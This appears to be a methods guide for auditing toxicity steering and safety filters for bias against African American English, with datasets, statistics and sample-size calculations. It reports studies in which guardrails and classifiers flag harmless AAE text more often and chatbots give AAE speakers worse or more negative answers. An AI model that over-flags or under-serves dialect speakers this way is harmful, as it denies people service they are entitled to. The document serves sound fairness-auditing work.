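The audit needs text that AAE speakers wrote for their own purposes, paired with reference English versions that have the same meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* introduces the largest such collection, REAL-AAE. It contains tweets of at least ten words, with usernames, links and emoji removed. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, translated each tweet into reference English and then translated the result back into AAE. The collection has 17,479 sets, each with the original tweet, the reference version and the back-translation.

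Three AAE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 of these sets. All three gave the same answer 91.3% of the time when judging whether the reference version kept the tweet's meaning. That figure measures their agreement rather than the translations' accuracy, but most translations were probably right, because one answer dominated several of the questions. Nobody checked the other 15,479 sets by hand, so an audit should start with the 2,000. None of the three speakers came from the South, and the researchers want to fill that gap.

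Paired tweets can differ in more than dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examined the 2,019 older pairs that Groenwold and colleagues built and Xu and colleagues used. In over 10% of pairs, the AAE tweet had more swear words than its reference version, despite the instructions to crowdworkers. One hostile tweet about men and pain became a mild remark ending "What do you think?" If steering affects those two versions differently, the missing insult may be the reason.

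REAL-AAE has a weakness of its own. People wrote the AAE tweets but a machine wrote the reference versions, and models often find machine-written text easier to predict. An auditor can deal with this by making three comparisons:

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Original AAE tweet and its reference version | Meaning | Writer, formality |
| Back-translated AAE and the reference version | Meaning, writer | Whether the AAE is natural |
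| Original AAE tweets and ordinary tweets in reference English | Platform, rough formality | Meaning |

Harvey and colleagues suggest the third comparison to keep formality similar. If excess loss (the extra rise in log perplexity on one group's text) appears in all three comparisons, dialect is the most likely cause. If it appears only in the first, the difference between human and machine writing could explain it.

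Converting reference English into AAE by machine can give misleading results, though it would be cheaper than having speakers rewrite it. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), 13 AAE speakers rewrote 1,216 reasoning problems to create a collection called ReDial. Models solved an average of 59.7% of the original problems and 52.9% of the rewritten ones. Automatically adding AAE features to the original problems also lowered performance, but by less. The researchers think automatic rules miss conversational habits that speakers include unconsciously.

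Machine-made dialect can also exaggerate an effect: the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested penalised rule-converted AAE much more consistently than human-written AAE.

Finally, the texts must be harmless, and AAE speakers should make that judgment rather than a toxicity classifier. The REAL-AAE questionnaire asks them whether a tweet contains wording that may look toxic and, if so, whether the meaning is toxic too. The paper doesn't report the answers, so an auditor may have to collect them again. The auditor should report results separately for tweets that look toxic but aren't, since steering is most likely to damage those.

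### Identity texts

For identity mentions, the auditor takes harmless sentences that mention a group and changes only the group word, as in "My cousin is gay and teaches maths" and "My cousin is straight and teaches maths". The word list should include majority groups such as Christians, which Xu and colleagues left out of theirs.

Someone should read every swapped sentence. Some swaps change the meaning ("That's so gay") and others produce nonsense, such as a Christian woman leading prayers at her mosque. Excess loss partly corrects for slightly odd sentences because it subtracts the model's loss with steering off, which the oddness also raises.

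It helps to report the loss on the group word separately from the loss on the rest of the sentence, because two problems that a developer would fix in different ways can produce the same average. Suppose steering makes "gay" 20 times less likely in a 20-token sentence and leaves the other words alone. The average excess loss is ln 20 / 20, or about 0.15 per token. Steering that made every token 14% less likely would produce the same figure, but the model would then be worse at the whole sentence, not just less likely to name the group.

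An audit should separately test the effect of the user's own identity. Haq and Saldías kept the task, the user's gender and his job (sales executive) the same, and changed only his stated race or nationality or the dialect of the instruction. A steering audit can do the same by adding one line about the user to each prompt. GeDi and similar methods use all the preceding text, so a line like "I'm Black" could change how they treat every later word.

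### Running the comparison

With the texts ready, the team goes through these steps:

1. Score every text with steering off and record the loss on each token.
2. Score the same texts at several steering strengths, including the one that users will get.
3. Cut each text in half and have the model continue the first half at each setting. Do this several times, because the model samples words at random.
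4. Measure toxicity at each setting on a separate set of prompts that tend to provoke abuse, in both dialects.

Testing steering at only one strength can be misleading. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* steered Phi-4 towards AAE, and the model's perplexity on AAE fell from 121.9 to 110.2 at a strength of 0.4 but rose to 140.3 at a strength of 1. The paper chose the strength on 1,000 pairs and took its final results from 2,000 others, which keeps researchers from picking a strength because it happened to do well on the test data.

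Auditors should compare methods at the same reduction in toxicity. Suppose that at their recommended settings, method A cuts toxicity by 30% with an excess loss of 0.05 on AAE, and method B cuts it by 60% with an excess loss of 0.15. B is the better choice for anyone who needs a 60% reduction if A's excess loss rises to 0.30 at that level, even though A looks fairer at the recommended settings.

### What to report

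**Excess loss.** This needs a confidence interval, and a paired bootstrap is a simple way to get one:

1. Draw pairs at random from the test set until the sample is as large as the original. Each pair can come up more than once.
2. Calculate excess loss on this sample.
3. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

An audit should report an interval for the change in perplexity that steering causes, not just separate intervals for perplexity before and after. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity on AAE fell from 67.7 (±4.8) to 64.1 (±4.4) under dialect steering. Most of the width of these intervals comes from differences between tweets. Because both figures use the same tweets, an interval for the change could be much narrower, so the heavy overlap between the two intervals doesn't show that steering had no effect.

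**False triggers.** For guardrails and gated steering, the audit reports how often each group's harmless text triggers an intervention. Suppose a guardrail flags 40 of 1,000 AAE texts and 20 of their reference versions, including 10 pairs in which it flags both. It then flags only the AAE version in 30 pairs and only the reference version in 10. McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both use, is based only on the 40 pairs in which one version is flagged and the other is not. If dialect made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time.

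To measure topic retention, human raters read the continuations without knowing which came from the steered model, and record whether each is still about the same subject. For identity texts, they also record whether it is still about the group.

**Dialect retention.** The REAL-AAE team's forced choice between an AAE and a reference English continuation is a quick test, but the result depends heavily on where the auditor cuts the sentence. After an AAE context, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 40% of the time with carefully matched cuts and 60% with cuts at the midpoint. The midpoint cuts often left the reference English continuation with a repeated or missing word, which made Phi-4 less likely to choose it. The cuts must therefore be the same with steering off and on.

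Results by grammatical feature are also useful, because an average over all AAE text could hide a loss that affects only some constructions. All six models in that study preferred reference English most strongly in clause-level constructions, especially negative concord ("ain't nobody home").

Ratings by dialect speakers depend heavily on how the auditor words the question. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), 228 Black Americans rated continuations on a scale from −2 to 2. When asked whether the text had features of AAE, they gave real tweets from an AAE collection an average of −0.57 and GPT-4o mini's imitations an average of 0.99. A steered model could therefore score well on that question by producing a caricature of AAE.

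REAL-AAE's questions avoid this problem. Raters judge which of two continuations sounds more like the same person kept writing, which follows more naturally, and whether either sounds exaggerated or stereotyped. However, REAL-AAE excludes posts with slurs or explicit sexual terms. An audit of toxicity steering should include some harmless posts with reclaimed slurs, if the raters agree to read them, because classifiers make many of their mistakes on such posts.

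### How many texts

False triggers are rare, so comparing them takes many texts. For two separate groups of prompts with trigger rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2% and 4%, this is

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

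Smaller gaps are much more expensive to find. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,820 prompts per group.

Pairing can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose the true trigger rates are 2% for the reference versions and 4% for the AAE versions. If both versions trigger in 1% of pairs, about 780 pairs are enough. If the reference version triggers only when the AAE version does, about 390 are enough. If the triggers on the two versions are unrelated, the auditor still needs about 1,140 pairs. The 2,000 checked sets in REAL-AAE should therefore be enough to detect a gap of this size, as long as most of them turn out to be harmless.

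Measuring excess loss takes fewer texts because every text contributes a measurement. If its standard deviation across pairs is 0.5, about 200 pairs are enough to detect an average of 0.1, roughly what Xu and colleagues found for GeDi on AAE.

These numbers assume a single comparison between independent texts. A thousand prompts from twenty people carry less information than a thousand from a thousand people. An audit of two groups at five steering strengths also makes ten comparisons, so one could easily look significant by chance. Lin and colleagues handle this with the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005 (0.05 / 10), the next below 0.0056 (0.05 / 9), and so on. The 2% and 4% example then needs about 1,930 prompts per group, instead of 1,140, to have an 80% chance of passing the strictest threshold.

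### Typos matched to the dialect

A model might handle AAE badly only because the text is unfamiliar, in which case any unusual text would suffer equally. Kim and colleagues separate the two explanations by adding typos to reference English until it is as far from the original as the AAE version is:

1. Convert the reference text and its AAE version into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and measure how similar they are.
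2. Add random typos to the reference text by replacing letters, deleting them or swapping neighbours.
3. Measure how similar the misspelled text is to the original. If it is more similar than the AAE version, add more typos; if it is less similar, use fewer. Repeat until the two similarities differ by at most 0.005.
4. Run the filter on the misspelled text, and average the results over five random sets of typos.
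5. Subtract the change that typos caused from the change that dialect caused. The remainder is the dialect penalty.

Two image-safety filters in their study show why this is worth doing. Rewording harmless prompts in AAE raised NSFW-T's false positive rate by 16.8 percentage points, while typos raised it by only 0.03, so unfamiliarity explains almost none of the increase. LatentGuard's rate rose by 4.3 points with AAE and 3.1 with typos, which leaves a dialect penalty of 1.2 points.

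To audit steering, an auditor could use the model's loss instead of embeddings to decide how many typos to add to the reference text. The auditor would add typos until the unsteered model's loss is as high as it is on the AAE version, and then turn steering on. If steering raises the loss by 0.30 more on AAE than on the clean reference text, and by 0.20 more on the misspelled text than on the clean text, only 0.10 of the extra increase is specific to AAE.

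The control has two weaknesses. Typos break words into unusual pieces, whereas "He in your group?" consists of ordinary words, so the two kinds of text may be equally hard for different reasons. Typos can also prevent a classifier from recognizing words. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a description of a grotesque monster scored 0.77 in reference English and 0.13 with typos. If a misspelled swear word or identity word no longer triggers steering, the control will make the dialect penalty look too large, so those words should not contain typos.

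### Separating dialect bias from translation errors

A model may also treat two versions of a tweet differently because the translation changed the meaning. The REAL-AAE team's answer is a measure called conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI), which uses the back-translations:

1. Have the model label the sentiment of all three versions of a tweet as positive, negative or neutral.
2. Keep only the sets where the original and the back-translation get the same label. If two AAE versions get different labels, the meaning may have drifted in translation.
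3. Of these, keep only the sets where most of the AAE speakers found the back-translation natural. A back-translation that had turned into reference English would make a poor check.
4. Count how often the reference version gets the same label as the original. This share is the cDGI.

As a formula,

cDGI = P(original label = reference label | original label = back-translation label)

A value of 1 means that changing the dialect never changed the label. The table shows the results without steering. The middle column is an estimate from other figures in the paper.

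| Model | Original and reference agree | Original and back-translation agree | cDGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 85% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Phi-4 | 81% | 94% | 0.83 |
| Mistral | 80% | 91% | 0.82 |
| Phi-3 | 78% | 97% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 49% | 46% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 50% | 0.53 |

The researchers conclude that translation drift explains only a small part of the disagreement and that dialect explains most of the rest. This is convincing for the first four models, which change their label more often when the dialect changes than when the tweet is only reworded in AAE. It is much less convincing for the last two, which change their label about half the time in both cases, so their low cDGI may have little to do with dialect. An auditor should report the middle column alongside cDGI.

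The team calculates both figures with steering off and on, using only the sets that pass steps 2 and 3 both times. Otherwise, steering could change the figures just by changing which sets are included. A drop in cDGI would suggest that steering has changed how the model interprets AAE, not only which words it is likely to produce.

### Graders that share the bias

The tool that grades the output can have the same bias as the steering. A scoring model that assigns low probability to AAE will score a steered model higher for switching to reference English. To check for this, the auditor can first use the tool to grade continuations that people wrote in both dialects. If it gives the AAE continuations lower marks and AAE speakers don't, it isn't fit to compare the groups.

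Using one classifier for both steering and grading can make steering appear to reduce abuse when it hasn't. Suppose 5% of a model's replies to AAE speakers are abusive, and the classifier flags all of these but also wrongly flags another 10% of replies because of their dialect. The measured toxicity rate is then 15%. If steering with the same classifier removes every wrongly flagged reply and none of the abuse, the measured rate falls by two thirds, to 5%, but users see as much abuse as before.

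Hartmann and colleagues found this circularity throughout the research that relied on Perspective, where researchers used it both to label training data and to evaluate the resulting models. Switching to another tool may not avoid this. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions on toxic comments, and PPLM and DExperts were trained on the same kind of data.

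Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Retraining had already made older scores hard to compare with newer ones. Pozzobon and colleagues found that rescoring with a later version changed the ranking of 37 models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. After the closure, nobody will be able to get Perspective scores for new text, including the output of steered models, and Hartmann and colleagues' archive covers only texts from existing datasets.

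A team comparing a new method with DExperts will therefore have to score both with the same new tool, using saved DExperts output or generating it again. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open classifiers with fixed versions. OpenAI's moderation tool doesn't meet that condition, because the company can change the underlying model without changing its name. Teams that still have access to Perspective can score their output before the end of the year and record the date and threshold.

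### Auditing from outside

Outsiders can't turn steering off or read token probabilities, so they can't measure excess loss. They can still test whether people who write in AAE get equally good service. Harvey and colleagues designed their audit for this situation. It requires only the ability to send a chatbot messages, and it uses requests people would actually make on the site. They tried it on Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, which gave worse answers to prompts in less prestigious dialects of English. Typos made the gaps larger.

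They created the dialect prompts with Multi-VALUE, a tool that applies grammatical rules, so the concerns about machine-made dialect apply here too. Combining their realistic tasks with Lin and colleagues' human rewriting would make a stronger test:

1. Collect tasks that suit the service and have answers that can be checked.
2. Pay AAE speakers to rewrite them. Have other speakers check that the result sounds natural, and a third person check that no facts have changed.
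3. Make a second copy of each version with typos, which gives four versions of every task.
4. Send each version several times, always in a new conversation and during the same few days, since the provider may update the system.
5. Record refusals, unfinished answers, mistakes and waiting times.

An auditor who uses problems with known answers can avoid relying on a biased grader and can catch errors that aren't obvious. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2% to 71.6% when the problems were in AAE, but a user who didn't know the answers might not have noticed anything wrong.

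A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a model serves users well. In Haq and Saldías's study, models almost never refused instructions that imitated AAE, but their answers were more negative in tone than their answers to reference English prompts, especially on politics and religion. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models served AAE users better.

If the audit finds a gap, the outsider still has to work out its cause. Some providers let customers adjust the safety filter, and some chatbots run on open models that anyone can test without a filter. If the gap shrinks when the filter is weaker or absent, the filter is probably part of the cause, but if the gap stays the same, the underlying model is the more likely cause.

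### Understanding AAE and writing in it

An audit also needs to define failure. The clearer goal is for the model to understand AAE well enough to answer a question equally well whichever dialect it is asked in. Whether the model should also write in AAE is disputed, including among Black Americans.

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they would want from AI assistants, a customer service bot, an educational avatar, and autocomplete for emails and text messages. For each, they could choose reference English, AAE, automatic matching, a user-controlled switch, or no preference. Reference English and the switch were the most popular choices overall. Participants leaned towards reference English for email but were more open to automatic matching in text messages. The sample was small, and 81 of the 104 had attended at least some college, so other AAE speakers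 may feel differently.

These survey answers make dialect retention hard to score. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that a preference for reference English does most harm when a model continues or edits a person's own writing. Email autocomplete does this, but participants wanted reference English most in email autocomplete. A steered model that drops AAE from a work email may be doing what the user wants, while the same change in a text to a friend could be unwelcome.

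A model that writes more AAE also risks sounding like mockery. In Sandoval and colleagues' rating study, Black Americans tended to disagree that real AAE tweets sounded like mockery (average −0.79), but leaned slightly toward agreeing that Llama 3's continuations of such tweets did (average 0.14).

An auditor can allow for this by explicitly asking the model to reply in AAE, with steering off and on, and having AAE speakers compare the replies. If only the unsteered model can write natural AAE, steering has removed an option that many people in the survey wanted, even if reference English is the right default.
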